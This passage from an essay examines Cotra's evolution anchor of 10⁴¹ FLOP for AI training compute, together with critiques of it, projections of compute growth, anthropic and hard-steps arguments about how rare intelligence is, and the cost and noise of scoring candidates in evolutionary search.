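The typical animal in this calculation is a nematode, a tiny roundworm. Estimates of the number alive at any moment range from 10²⁰ to 10²². The best-studied species has about 7,500 synapses (connections between neurons), and Cotra assumed about 10,000 FLOP/s per worm. Animals with neurons appeared around 600 million years ago, or nearly 2 × 10¹⁶ seconds, which she rounded down to 10¹⁶.

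Worms account for most of the total, though they may seem an odd stand-in for human ancestors. At Cotra's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per human brain, seven billion people come to 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s, slightly less than the worms' 10²⁵. People did not exist for nearly all of evolutionary history, while the number of tiny animals has probably stayed about the same.

Cotra's total is close to the bottom of Shulman and Bostrom's corrected range, although they counted insects and she counted worms. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because both figures depend on a simple model of the neuron. Cotra's sum assumes about one operation per second for each synapse, and the lowest row of Shulman and Bostrom's assumes one for each neuron. If brains need more detailed simulation than this, the total should be several orders of magnitude higher.

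Cotra meant the anchor to be conservative. It assumes that human designers have done almost nothing to improve on natural selection starting from a randomly connected net of a few dozen nerve cells. She saw fairly simple ways to do better. The size of a wild population depends on how much its surroundings can support, so evolution probably involved far more animals than necessary. Survival is also a noisy test, since a well-designed animal may die by bad luck. She still left the anchor at 10⁴¹, partly to make up for computing that her sum leaves out, which she admitted was "an easy fudge". The sum omits the evolution of whatever came before true neurons, and for an animal with very few neurons, simulating its DNA adequately might take more computing than simulating its nervous system.

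She gave only a 10% chance that 10⁴¹ FLOP was roughly the minimum needed with the methods of 2020. She gave 80% to lower estimates and the remaining 10% to the possibility that even evolution's total would be too little. One of the lower estimates was based on the computing that a human brain performs in its first 32 years, about 10²⁴ FLOP before an upward adjustment. Three others were projections from existing neural networks, with medians between 10³¹ and 10³⁸ FLOP.

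She thought 10⁴¹ FLOP was probably enough partly because machine learning had already matched animals at some skills with a tiny fraction of evolution's computing. AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the strategy game StarCraft II, took about 10²³ FLOP to train, which is less than evolution used in a second. If ability increased with computing at the same rate in both cases, AlphaStar would be about as capable as the first jellyfish-like animals. The comparison favors AlphaStar, because it only has to play one game, while a jellyfish has to feed, grow and breed. DeepMind also trained it by gradient descent, so it provides little evidence about selection on computers.

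### What a count of neurons leaves out

A brain develops in response to its surroundings, and neither estimate includes the computing needed to simulate them. Sempere's *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (2022) gives the example of a computer learning to play Go, which has to keep track of the board as well as run the player. Sempere didn't know how detailed a simulated world would have to be to produce intelligent life. His examples were the video game Minecraft, which needs hardware capable of about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, and an Earth-sized planet with a complex atmosphere.

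*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) collected the criticisms of Cotra's figure and tried to quantify each. Ahuja and Schmidt calculated that a billion years of Minecraft would add 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and a billion years of an existing atmospheric simulation about 4 × 10²⁹. Even the larger amount is only four trillionths of Cotra's figure.

But both figures cover only a single world, simulated at a level of detail that suits people. If each of the 10²¹ worms needed its own copy of Minecraft, the computing required would be 5 × 10⁴⁸ FLOP, or fifty million times the anchor. A shared world would need much less. If it took as much computing as all the neurons together, the total would only double, and there would be 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for every square metre of the Earth's surface. That is plenty for a landscape with a few people in it, but with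 two million worms per square metre, it leaves just 10,000 FLOP/s for each worm's surroundings.

A blogger who writes as Meandering Moose made the most extreme version of the objection, proposing to simulate evolution molecule by molecule. The total is 10⁶⁰ FLOP, assuming one operation per second for each atom, 10²⁸ atoms per person, ten billion people and a factor of a million for all other life. Ahuja and Schmidt reply that the factor of a million seems arbitrary and that, arguably, not all of those atoms mattered for intelligence to develop. They also think one operation per atom is far too few because atoms interact, so this method could give an even higher figure.

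Shulman and Bostrom had already answered this kind of pessimism. They doubted that the best world for evolving intelligence would be the one that copies nature most closely. An experimenter could instead use abstract problems that reward reasoning, without having to reward quick reflexes or sharp eyesight. They also thought that a good test might need far fewer operations than simulating the whole brain for a whole lifetime. This is plausible, but it changes what the estimate is based on. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about fifteen hours looking for the least detailed world in which intelligence might evolve, then gave up, partly because an estimate for a smaller world with fewer animals would be based on somebody's guess about what might be enough rather than on what evolution did.

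Ege Erdil, whose notes Ahuja and Schmidt summarise, approached the problem through energy. The Earth's yearly energy budget is about 4 × 10²⁴ joules. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy that rises with temperature. At three degrees above absolute zero, roughly the temperature of deep space, the minimum is 3 × 10⁻²³ joules, so the Earth's energy could pay for about 10⁴⁷ erasures a year. Erdil then made four reductions:

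- two orders of magnitude because the Earth's surface is a hundred times warmer than that;
- two or three because a single arithmetic operation probably takes 100 to 1,000 erasures;
- four or five because real physical systems are much less efficient than the limit;
- two or three because most of the energy plays no part in evolution.

He arrived at about 10³⁶ FLOP a year, or 10⁴⁵ over a billion years. Using all the smallest reductions gives 10⁴⁶, and using all the largest gives 10⁴³.

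Ahuja and Schmidt thought this ceiling too high. They replaced the theoretical limit with the computing efficiency of a human brain or a whole human body, and got ceilings of 6 × 10⁴⁰ and 2 × 10⁴⁰, both slightly below Cotra's estimate. The brain's efficiency can hardly explain so large a drop. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and about 20 watts, a brain performs 5 × 10¹³ operations per joule, which is within the range that Erdil's reductions already imply. A ceiling near 10⁴⁰ also requires counting much less of the Earth's energy, or assuming that brains compute much less than Cotra thought. Ahuja and Schmidt acknowledge a more basic weakness in any energy ceiling. Simulating a process can take more energy than the process itself, so the Earth's energy supply limits how much computation evolution could have done, but not how much it would take to imitate evolution.

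Jennifer Lin, who reviewed Cotra's report, agreed that a rerun would need an environment and simulated bodies to connect the brains to it. She also pointed out that evolution searched over a much wider variety of brain designs than the neural networks of 2020 allow. In a brain, signals run forwards and backwards through a complicated network, and the network changes during the animal's life. Lin suggested listing the designs that evolution could have reached and calculating how much computing it would take to search through them all, but neither she nor Ahuja and Schmidt could estimate the amount. Her point is more about what the computing could achieve than about raising the 10⁴¹ figure. Using as much computing as evolution did would not help if the candidates' encoding couldn't express a brain as good as a human one.

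### How much of the history a search could skip

A deliberate search avoids waste, and the savings could easily outweigh these additions. Shulman and Bostrom wrote that, for all they knew, the savings might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. With their very simple neuron model, the total is 3 × 10⁴⁴ FLOP, which these savings would cut to 3 × 10³⁹, 3 × 10³⁴ or 3 × 10¹⁹. The first is far beyond any existing computer. A single AI chip running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would finish the last in about eight hours.

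Counting evaluations gives a somewhat firmer estimate of the total. By Worden's estimate of the information in an animal brain, a search that keeps the best of a thousand candidates in each generation would need at least a million generations, or a billion evaluations. If every evaluation simulated a human brain for 32 years, at 10²⁴ FLOP each, the total would be 10³³ FLOP, eight orders of magnitude below the anchor. This is close to a best case, because it uses Worden's low estimate of how fast brains gained information and assumes that every generation gains as much as the theory allows. On a fitness landscape with dead ends or long flat stretches, most generations would gain little or nothing.

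A search could also begin partway through evolutionary history. Hannun (2021), in *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence*, describes the choice of starting point as a trade-off between assumptions and computing. A designer who starts with artificial chemicals has to assume very little, but must wait for reproduction and heredity to emerge, and may not recognise them when they do. Starting later saves computing, but the designer then has to write down everything that evolution had worked out by that stage, and any mistake may rule out the designs that would have led to intelligence. Hannun proposes choosing the starting point *S* that minimises

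*A*(*S*) + *T*(*S*),

where *A* measures how much the designer's assumptions narrow the possible outcomes and *T* is the computing time still needed.

Hannun suggests starting with a digital counterpart of the first large multicellular organisms, which appeared about a billion years ago. Biologists understand such simple organisms fairly well, and complexity rose steeply soon afterwards. His preferred method is a search in which the encoding, the variation operators and the fitness function can all evolve along with the candidates. His starting point is a reasonable guess, but the formula doesn't establish it. Assumptions and computing time have no common unit, so the best starting point depends on how one weighs them, and Hannun plotted the growth of complexity by his own judgement.

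Hannun's starting point doesn't reduce the two main estimates, which include nothing earlier. If the simulation still includes all the world's worms, beginning 60 million years ago instead of 600 million cuts the total by only a factor of ten. Leaving out other species saves more. With fewer than ten million people alive at a time and 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for each brain, the last million years of human evolution took at most about 3 × 10³⁵ FLOP, more than five orders of magnitude below the anchor. But a search that began with early humans would need the design of their brains, which nobody knows how to write down.

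### The gap in 2026

Cotra's anchor is about 2 × 10¹⁴ times the computing that went into Grok 4. The gap was wider in 2022, when Google's PaLM was one of the largest models. PaLM took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which Epoch AI then put at 17 orders of magnitude below the anchor. According to Epoch AI (2026), the computing used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on Cotra's forecast by the blogger Scott Alexander, uses two other rates, both calculated from Epoch AI's data. Real computing, meaning the FLOP that go into a training run, grows 3.6 times a year. Better algorithms make each FLOP about three times as useful every year, and combining the two gives growth of 10.7 times a year in *effective* computing. (The retrospective gives the evolution anchor as 10⁴⁵ FLOP, but that is Erdil's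 ceiling, not Cotra's figure.) If these rates continued indefinitely, the largest training run would reach each total after the following number of years, counting from Grok 4:

| What the computing would cover | FLOP | Multiple of Grok 4 | Years at 3.6× | Years at 5× | Years at 10.7× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A billion 32-year tests of a human brain | 10³³ | 2 × 10⁶ | 11 | 9 | 6 |
| All human brains for the last million years | 3 × 10³⁵ | 6 × 10⁸ | 16 | 13 | 9 |
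| Cotra's evolution anchor | 10⁴¹ | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 26 | 20 | 14 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, very simple neuron | 3 × 10⁴⁴ | 6 × 10¹⁷ | 32 | 25 | 17 |
| Erdil's ceiling | 10⁴⁵ | 2 × 10¹⁸ | 33 | 26 | 18 |
| Every atom, by Meandering Moose's sum | 10⁶⁰ | 2 × 10³³ | 60 | 48 | 32 |

The last row is a reason to distrust the others, because exponential growth makes any total achievable within a human lifetime, including one for simulating people atom by atom. The blogger Nostalgebraist similarly complained that Cotra's forecast as a whole amounted to assuming that Moore's law, the long-running exponential improvement in computer chips, would never end.

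Growth can't continue at these rates for decades, because much of it comes from higher spending. Epoch AI finds that the cost of training the largest models rises 3.5 times a year. If that continued for twenty years, the cost of a training run would rise from $100 million to about 8 × 10¹⁸ dollars, tens of thousands of times what the world produces in a year.

Energy is just as serious a problem. The largest AI data centre in Epoch AI's records, the Anthropic–Amazon site at New Carlisle, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips and a power capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip, the site would take 4.5 trillion years to perform 10⁴¹ FLOP and would use as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun in 40,000 years. Finishing within a year on all the sunlight that reaches the Earth would require chips about 40,000 times as efficient.

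Epoch AI expects current trends to continue until 2030. Five years of fivefold annual growth from Grok 4 would produce a run of about 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP, still nearly eleven orders of magnitude short of the anchor. If growth then fell back to the pace that Shulman and Bostrom assumed, closing the gap would take another 72 years. But longer training runs account for about a third of the growth since 2018, and Epoch AI notes that growth could slow after 2027 if companies stop lengthening them, unless they use more chips instead. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate, the anchor is 36 years away.

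The column for effective computing is an even less reliable guide to evolutionary search. Its threefold yearly gain comes from better ways of training today's AI models. Some of these would also help a search, since a network that needs fewer operations takes less computing to test. But better training text and more efficient use of gradients don't help a search that uses neither, and they don't reduce the computing needed to simulate a world. Using this growth rate also risks counting the same improvement twice. The reductions of 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude that Shulman and Bostrom hoped for would come from better methods, so anyone who has already subtracted them from the total can't also use a growth rate that includes better methods.

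Even for ordinary machine learning, the rate is hard to estimate. Cotra relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computing needed to match a 2012 system fell 44-fold in seven years, and she assumed that progress on a transformative model would be somewhat slower. According to Astral Codex Ten, this was the forecast's largest error, because she expected gains of about 30% a year and the actual gains were about 200%. Later research found that the measured rate can differ by a factor of ten between easy tasks and hard ones. None of these measurements shows whether an evolutionary search for general intelligence would improve faster or slower than ordinary machine learning.

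### What gradient descent achieved with far less

Models trained with less than a hundred-trillionth of the anchor's computing now do software work that takes skilled people many hours. Highly capable machines therefore need far less than 10⁴¹ FLOP, and the anchor has proved as conservative as Cotra intended. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, had argued that she should give the anchor a weight of 3% instead of 10%, because evolutionary algorithms are so inefficient. He was questioning how likely engineers are to need that much computing, which doesn't affect the estimate of how much evolution used.

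Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted to discard such anchors. He argued that progress in AI comes from new kinds of algorithm, so the amount of computing an old method would need is little help in predicting when a new one will succeed. Scott Alexander compared the approach to a Victorian scientist extrapolating the growth of ships and predicting space travel when they reach the size of the Moon. Carl Shulman replied that researchers tend to find the best algorithms for a given amount of computing soon after the hardware arrives, so hardware still determines how fast AI progresses.

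Events have favoured Shulman's side on the method and Yudkowsky's on the date. The 2026 retrospective finds that the paradigm hasn't changed since Cotra wrote and that performance has mostly kept improving predictably with computing. But Cotra's forecast centred on the 2050s, which Yudkowsky had thought too late, and an updated version of her model that uses the measured growth rates gives a date of about 2030. The evolution anchor had little to do with either result. Alexander found that keeping only the most plausible anchor, a human brain that has to plan hours or days ahead, hardly changes the forecast.

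Comparing 10²⁶ with 10⁴¹ also overstates gradient descent's advantage. Language models learn from text written by people, whom natural selection had to produce first, and Grok 4's total includes none of the computing that went into their brains. Such totals also don't measure ability very well. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 was pretrained on more data than any earlier model but was not markedly better than smaller ones such as GPT-5.

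These models are built from units far simpler than a Hodgkin–Huxley neuron, so a candidate in an evolutionary search could have the same abilities without the detailed simulation that takes Shulman and Bostrom's range up to 10⁵¹. Their success provides much less evidence about how many candidates the search would have to test. The anchor's 10⁴¹ FLOP equals the compute of 2 × 10¹⁴ training runs as large as Grok 4's. Whether any such number would be enough depends partly on how lucky evolution was on Earth, and Erdil allows up to six more orders of magnitude for that.

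## Could the evolution of intelligence on Earth have been a rare accident?

Cotra's estimate of 10⁴¹ FLOP covers the history of one planet. If intelligence rarely evolves, that much computing would usually fail to produce it. Shulman and Bostrom describe an extreme case they call Hard Intelligence, in which only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life ever produces human-level minds. The inhabitants of that planet would still find that evolution had produced them. This is an *observation selection effect*, a bias that arises because only planets with observers have anyone to study their history.

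The effect could make a large difference to a search on computers. If one planet in a million evolves intelligence, someone who faithfully reran the Earth's history would need about a million runs, or 10⁴⁷ FLOP. If the odds are one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, no amount of hardware would be enough.

### Reasoning from one's own existence

Philosophers disagree about whether our existence is evidence that intelligence evolves easily. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main views with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or 1,000 if it lands tails, each in a separate numbered room. You know this and discover that your room number is between 1 and 10. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

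According to the *Self-Sampling Assumption* (SSA), you should reason as if you were a random pick from all the observers who actually exist in some reference class, such as everyone in the rooms. Before you see your number, heads and tails are equally likely. If the coin landed heads, everybody has a number up to 10, but if it landed tails, only 1% of people do. The probability of heads is therefore

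(½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 0.01) = 100/101, or about 99%.

Under the *Self-Indication Assumption* (SIA), your existence is also evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. Tails creates 100 times as many people, so before you see your number, tails is 100 times as likely as heads. A low number is 100 times as likely under heads, so seeing one makes heads and tails equally likely.

| Rule | Probability of heads before seeing the number | After seeing it |
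|---|---|---|
| SSA alone | 1/2 | 100/101 |
| SSA with SIA | 1/101 | 1/2 |

The same reasoning applies to planets. If the reference class is all evolved intelligent beings, every member lives on a planet where intelligence evolved, whether such planets are common or rare. Under SSA alone, our existence therefore leaves the odds unchanged. Under SIA, anyone who began with even odds between easy intelligence and Hard Intelligence should favour the former by 10¹⁰⁰⁰ to one, because there would be that many times more observers like us if intelligence evolved easily. If biologists found evidence favouring Hard Intelligence by a trillion trillion to one, the odds would fall only to 10⁹⁷⁶ to one.

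SIA would make the evolutionary argument work almost regardless of the biology, which is a reason to be suspicious of SIA. It also implies that anyone who assigns any nonzero probability to a world with infinitely many observers like us should be certain of living in one. Even SIA doesn't favour the easiest possible evolution, because if intelligence usually arose quickly, few civilisations would find that theirs took billions of years, as ours did, and earlier civilisations might have colonised the Earth before people could evolve.

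Under SSA, biologists have more to find out. Human ancestors did not need echolocation, so nothing guaranteed that we would find it on Earth. Suppose the share of planets with observers that also have echolocating animals is equally likely to be 1% or 100%. Finding such animals here makes the second figure 100 times as likely as the first. Abilities that evolved outside our line of descent can provide the same kind of evidence about intelligence.

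### Clever animals outside the human line

Moravec's octopuses and crows provide evidence of this kind. Shulman and Bostrom give these dates for the last ancestors that they and elephants shared with us:

| Animals | Last common ancestor with humans | Some of their abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Octopuses | At least 560 million years ago | Memory, visual communication, tool use |
| Crows and ravens | About 300 million years ago | Making tools, deceiving thieves to protect stored food |
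| Elephants | About 100 million years ago | Tool use, a sense of number, recognising themselves in mirrors |

The ancestor we share with octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Complex brains evolved separately in several lines of its descendants, an example of convergent evolution. One descendant, a captive crow named Betty, bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. If evolving a crow's brain from that worm's nervous system had required extraordinary luck, it would be very surprising for several lineages on one planet to have evolved complex brains in similar ways.

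All these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor, so convergence can't show how hard neurons were to evolve. The ancestor may also have had some less obvious feature that made large brains possible. Eyes, for example, evolved in many lineages, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins that the ancestor already had. The animals also evolved on the same planet, so convergence can't rule out that Earth's geology or solar system was unusually favourable.

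The last step to human-level intelligence may be hard. A crow's brain, for example, may work in a way that can't be extended much further, just as chess programs play brilliantly but can't easily be adapted to other tasks. But the absence of a second human-level species isn't strong evidence that the step is hard. People have caused mass extinctions, the other hominids have all died out, and our species now dominates the niche for tool-users. If the first intelligent species usually prevents a second from evolving, most civilisations will find themselves alone on their planets even where the last step is easy.

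### Carter's hard steps

In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter argued from timing that intelligence rarely evolves. It took more than four billion years to evolve on Earth, and the brightening Sun will probably make the planet uninhabitable in about another billion. Carter saw no reason why the time evolution typically needs should match the time a star keeps a planet habitable. If evolution typically needed much less time, we would probably have appeared much earlier. He concluded that it typically needs far more time than any planet has. If so, most planets become uninhabitable before intelligence evolves, and on the few where it does evolve, it tends to appear fairly late.

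The argument depends on unrelated processes rarely having similar timescales. *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) checks this against about 3,000 radioactive isotopes and finds only 38 with half-lives within a factor of ten of one year. But half-lives range from tiny fractions of a second to far longer than the age of the universe. Someone who already thinks that evolving intelligence takes billions of years on any planet should be less surprised that it took about as long as the Sun's lifetime.

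Carter's model supposes that intelligence requires *n* hard steps, in order. Each has a constant chance of happening per year, and an average waiting time β much longer than the habitable period *T*. The chance that a planet completes them all in time is then approximately

*T*ⁿ / (*n*! × β₁ × β₂ × … × βₙ).

On the planets that succeed, the steps fall at random moments across the habitable period, so the average gap between them is *T*/(*n* + 1), and so is the average time left at the end. The chance that such a planet finished by an earlier time *t* is (*t*/*T*)ⁿ. With a habitable period of 5.5 billion years, of which 4.4 billion have passed, this gives:

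| Hard steps | Chance of finishing as early as we did | Average time left, in millions of years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 2,750 |
| 3 | 51% | 1,375 |
| 7 | 21% | 690 |
| 20 | 1% | 260 |
| 100 | 2 in 10 billion | 54 |

When Carter first wrote, scientists thought the Earth had about four billion habitable years left, which suggested only one or two hard steps. The estimate is now about one billion, and later researchers have favoured four to six steps, though up to twelve fit reasonably well. If there had been hundreds of lucky steps, we would have appeared much closer to the end of the Earth's habitable period. Luck therefore can't have sped up all of evolution, and ordinary selection must have worked about as fast as the record suggests between the few hard steps.

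We can't tell from the record how hard those few steps were. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Shulman and Bostrom quote, compares them to five locks that a person has one hour to pick by trial and error. Among the people who succeed, a lock that takes a million years to pick on average will have taken about as long as one that averages ten hours, because both must have opened within the hour. Five evolutionary steps averaging 100 billion years each would succeed on about one planet in 240 million, and five averaging ten trillion years each on about one in 2 × 10¹⁸, but the successful planets would have nearly the same histories in both cases.

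In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (2021), Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues tried anyway to estimate the waiting times for the origin of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and human intelligence. They started by assuming that each waiting time was equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude. After accounting for the dates of the transitions and the selection effect, they found that the waiting times probably exceed the Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many orders of magnitude. They also found a substantial probability that the chance of intelligent life evolving on a given planet is below one in 10²⁴, which is low enough that we could easily be alone in the observable universe.

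This conclusion depends heavily on the longest waiting times Snyder-Beattie and colleagues allow. Beyond a certain length, longer waits fit the dates just as well, so the data can't rule them out. They defend the long waits by pointing out that if a transition needs *N* yes-or-no elements to come together by chance, its rate falls as 2⁻ᴺ. This argument is more convincing for the origin of life, when there was no selection, than for brains, which evolved under selection throughout. They suggest that language might have required a rare combination of genes that were useless separately, but acknowledge that other researchers think it evolved gradually under selection.

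The early appearance of life on Earth doesn't settle the question either. *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) explains that if later evolutionary steps take a very long time, only planets where life began early are likely to produce intelligent observers.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use the model to predict that planets around M dwarfs are uninhabitable, which astronomers can test. Most stars are M dwarfs, which are smaller and dimmer than the Sun and last much longer. With five hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has up to 100,000 times the chance of producing intelligence. If planets around M dwarfs were habitable, nearly all observers should live on them, and it would be surprising that we orbit a different kind of star.

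### A history without hard steps

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that there may have been no hard steps. For much of its history, the Earth may have been unsuitable for complex cells, animals or people. In their account, new kinds of life became possible one after another as the global environment changed, and each evolved relatively soon afterwards, so people arrived "on time" rather than early or late.

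Five popular candidates for hard steps, or improbable evolutionary transitions, are the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, multicellular animals and *Homo sapiens*. Something that evolved only once need not have been improbable, because the first organisms to make a transition may have prevented any others from doing so. Humans, for example, may have prevented other species from evolving human-level intelligence.

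If this account is right, it helps the case for evolutionary search, because a program doesn't have to wait for oxygen to build up. But Mills and colleagues offer it as a potential alternative, and it doesn't fully explain Carter's coincidence, because there is no obvious reason why an atmosphere should take about as long to change as the Sun keeps a planet like Earth habitable. Perhaps it takes much longer on most planets. Intelligence would then still be rare, but for reasons that don't limit evolutionary search on a computer.

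Hanson replied in *Life Without Hard Steps?* that roughly three to nine hard steps fit most of the facts reasonably well. He accepted that there could be fewer if some of the time was taken up by delays or by waiting for suitable conditions. The dates alone are hardly enough to distinguish such a mixture from a history of only hard steps.

Watson's *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* defends Carter's model partly because it is the simplest explanation for why we see no sign of aliens. *A lonely universe* (2022), a review of Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' paper, points out that about two-thirds of the Earth-like planets found so far are older than Earth, typically by about two billion years. If intelligence were common, many civilisations should have had a long head start on us. However, we would also see no sign of them if they usually destroyed themselves or could not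 travel between stars.

In *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall extend Carter's model to include catastrophes that undo a transition. If an asteroid can wipe out every organism with a crucial innovation, the planets where intelligence evolves will tend to be those that completed the next steps quickly. Hard steps could then lie closer together than Carter's model allows, which makes it harder to estimate how many there were. Shulman and Bostrom think that plausible rates of catastrophe would make only a modest difference, because longer gaps between disasters also allow more time for hard steps.

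More recently, Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026) argue in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* that the genetic code and symbolic language were hard to evolve because each required a code, a mechanism to interpret it and feedback to keep the two working together, all at about the same time. The genetic code, for example, specifies the molecules that read it. Their mathematical analysis suggests that evolution can reach such an arrangement only by a narrow path, but they present the link to the rarity of advanced societies as a conjecture.

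Programmers already have codes and interpreters, so a search on computers doesn't need to evolve a counterpart to the genetic code. Language is a bigger problem for the evolutionary argument. No octopus, crow or elephant has a human-like language, so convergence can't show that it is easy to evolve. A search could start with models trained on human text, but it would then use the result of language's evolution instead of repeating it.

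### How much more computing luck would require

Ege Erdil asked in *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* how much this possibility should raise the estimate of the computing required. If intelligence evolves on only one planet in *N*, the simplest correction is to multiply the estimate by *N*. In an infinite universe, *N* could be arbitrarily large, which would make the anchor worthless as an upper bound.

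John Schulman, an AI researcher, replied that *N* separate runs are much less useful than one run *N* times as long. By Carter's formula, with six hard steps, doubling the number of planets doubles the chance of success, but doubling the length of a run multiplies it by 64. A simulated planet has no ageing Sun, so the run can continue as long as the hardware lasts.

Erdil combined this point with Hanson's model of expanding alien civilisations, in which one such civilisation arises for every 10²⁰ planets, after about six hard steps. Making up for those odds would take 10²⁰ separate runs, or a single run about 2,000 (10^(20/6)) times as long. The single run would have to be about five million times as long if there were three hard steps, and about fifty times as long if there were twelve. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, Erdil concluded that the correction is probably no more than six orders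 of magnitude, which puts the total between 10⁴¹ and 10⁴⁷ FLOP.

This calculation assumes the steps are about equally hard. If one step accounts for nearly all the improbability, a longer run raises the chance of success only in proportion to its length, and the correction approaches twenty orders of magnitude. The dates can't rule this out, as Hanson's lock example shows.

Another participant in the discussion suggested that evolution might just as easily have been unlucky, so the errors roughly cancel. Someone replied that the absence of aliens makes good luck more likely, but that all of the luck may have come at the origin of life. In that case, a search that starts with neural networks doesn't have to repeat that luck.

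Erdil also argued that no correction may be needed, because the abilities that matter most developed within the last ten million years. Hard steps should be hundreds of millions of years apart, so the change from apes to humans looks too quick to be one. Shulman and Bostrom use the same model to draw the weaker conclusion that at most one hard step has occurred in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. Their conclusion is safer because, if the last step became possible when large brains first appeared, it may have taken hundreds of millions of years to occur, and the apes in which it occurred could still have changed quickly.

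## What does it cost to test each candidate, and what happens when the test is cheap?

If evolving intelligence takes luck, a search has to test more candidates, and the extra expense depends on the price of a single test. For a search that tests the same number of candidates in every generation,

total cost = candidates per generation × generations × cost per evaluation.

Suppose a developer can use 10²⁷ FLOP, about twice what went into Grok 4. The candidates are models the size of a human brain, which by Cotra's estimate need 10¹⁵ FLOP/s to run. Testing a finished model for an hour takes 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the developer can test about 280 million of them. If each candidate first has to learn for as long as a 32-year-old person has, the developer can test only about 1,000.

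| Running time per candidate | FLOP per evaluation | Candidates that 10²⁷ FLOP can test |
|---|---|---|
| One second | 10¹⁵ | 10¹² |
| One hour | 3.6 × 10¹⁸ | 280 million |
| One month | 2.6 × 10²¹ | 390,000 |
| One year | 3.2 × 10²² | 32,000 |
| 32 years | 10²⁴ | 1,000 |

A single generation of 1,000 lifetimes applies ten bits of selection. Dividing the same lifetimes into 500 generations of two candidates each applies 500 bits, only an eighth of the 4,000 bits that brains gained over the last million years in Worden's illustration. Even on hardware that runs each model a thousand times faster than a brain, those 500 generations would take 16 years. The hour-long exams, in generations of 1,000, apply about 2.8 million bits, more than a quarter of what Worden allows for the whole design of an animal brain.

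The formula leaves out the computing needed to make the candidates. Random mutation needs almost none, but a language model that writes each candidate may use more than a quick test does.

### Why general intelligence is expensive to score

An hour-long exam measures what a model can already do. Much of what people mean by intelligence is the ability to learn, and a test can measure that only after the candidate has had something to learn and enough time to learn it. A search that relies on short exams may therefore produce candidates with more built-in skills instead of better learners.

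Long tasks also take a long time to judge. To find out whether a model can carry out a month-long research project, the developer has to let it work until the project ends, and may then learn only that it failed. A pass-or-fail test provides at most one bit of information per candidate, which happens when half of the candidates pass. If one in 1,000 passes, the average falls to about 0.011 bits, because failure is so predictable. Marking each stage of the project separately would provide more information sooner, but the developer would need to know which stages matter.

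The candidate also needs surroundings to act in, and simulating them adds to the computation each test requires. Shulman and Bostrom mention that some AI programs, such as theorem-provers and players of simple games, developed in very abstract worlds. Such worlds take little computation to simulate, but each exercises only a few of the abilities a general test would have to cover.

### Luck in the scores

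Suppose each of 1,000 candidates would solve half of all tasks of a certain kind. The developer tests each one on 100 of these tasks, drawn at random. The scores vary around 50 with a standard deviation of 5, so the best of the thousand scores about 66. Selection keeps that candidate although it is no better than the other 999. If the search then records 66 as the score to beat, a candidate that would solve 60% of all such tasks has less than a one in ten chance of replacing it.

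The random error in a test falls as one over the square root of the number of trials, so halving it takes four times as many. If one model solves 50% of tasks and another solves 52%, each has to attempt about 5,000 tasks for the gap between them to equal two standard errors. If each task takes a brain-sized model an hour, testing one candidate takes 1.8 × 10²² FLOP, and the budget of 10²⁷ FLOP covers about 56,000 candidates, compared with 280 million if each attempted a single task.

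When the budget is fixed, testing each candidate more often means testing fewer of them. Suppose the candidates' true abilities follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and a single test has a random error with a standard deviation of 3. If the developer tests *N* candidates *n* times each, the true ability of the winner averages

*M* / √(1 + 9/*n*),

where *M* is the average score of the best of *N* when there is no error. With 1,000 tests in total, the developer can choose between these plans:

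| Candidates | Tests of each | Winner's measured score | Winner's true ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 10.2 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 10 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 20 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 100 | 1.6 | 1.5 |

If 1,000 candidates are tested once each, nine tenths of the winner's apparent lead is luck. Testing 50 candidates 20 times each takes the same number of tests and nearly doubles the real gain, even though the winning score looks much less impressive. Testing ten candidates 100 times each measures them accurately but leaves too few to choose from. A developer can often do better than any of these plans by testing every candidate once and retesting only the leaders on new tasks.

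### Fields with fast, reliable tests

Evolutionary search works best where a computer can score a candidate quickly and accurately. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Barbarians at the Gate* that this is true of research on the performance of computer systems, which includes designing programs that schedule jobs, route data or share work among processors. To test a scheduler, researchers run it on recorded workloads and measure how well it does. They can easily check that it hasn't dropped any jobs, and the code that the search changes is usually short enough for a person to read. A simulator can often take the place of the real network or data centre, which makes it practical to test many bad candidates.

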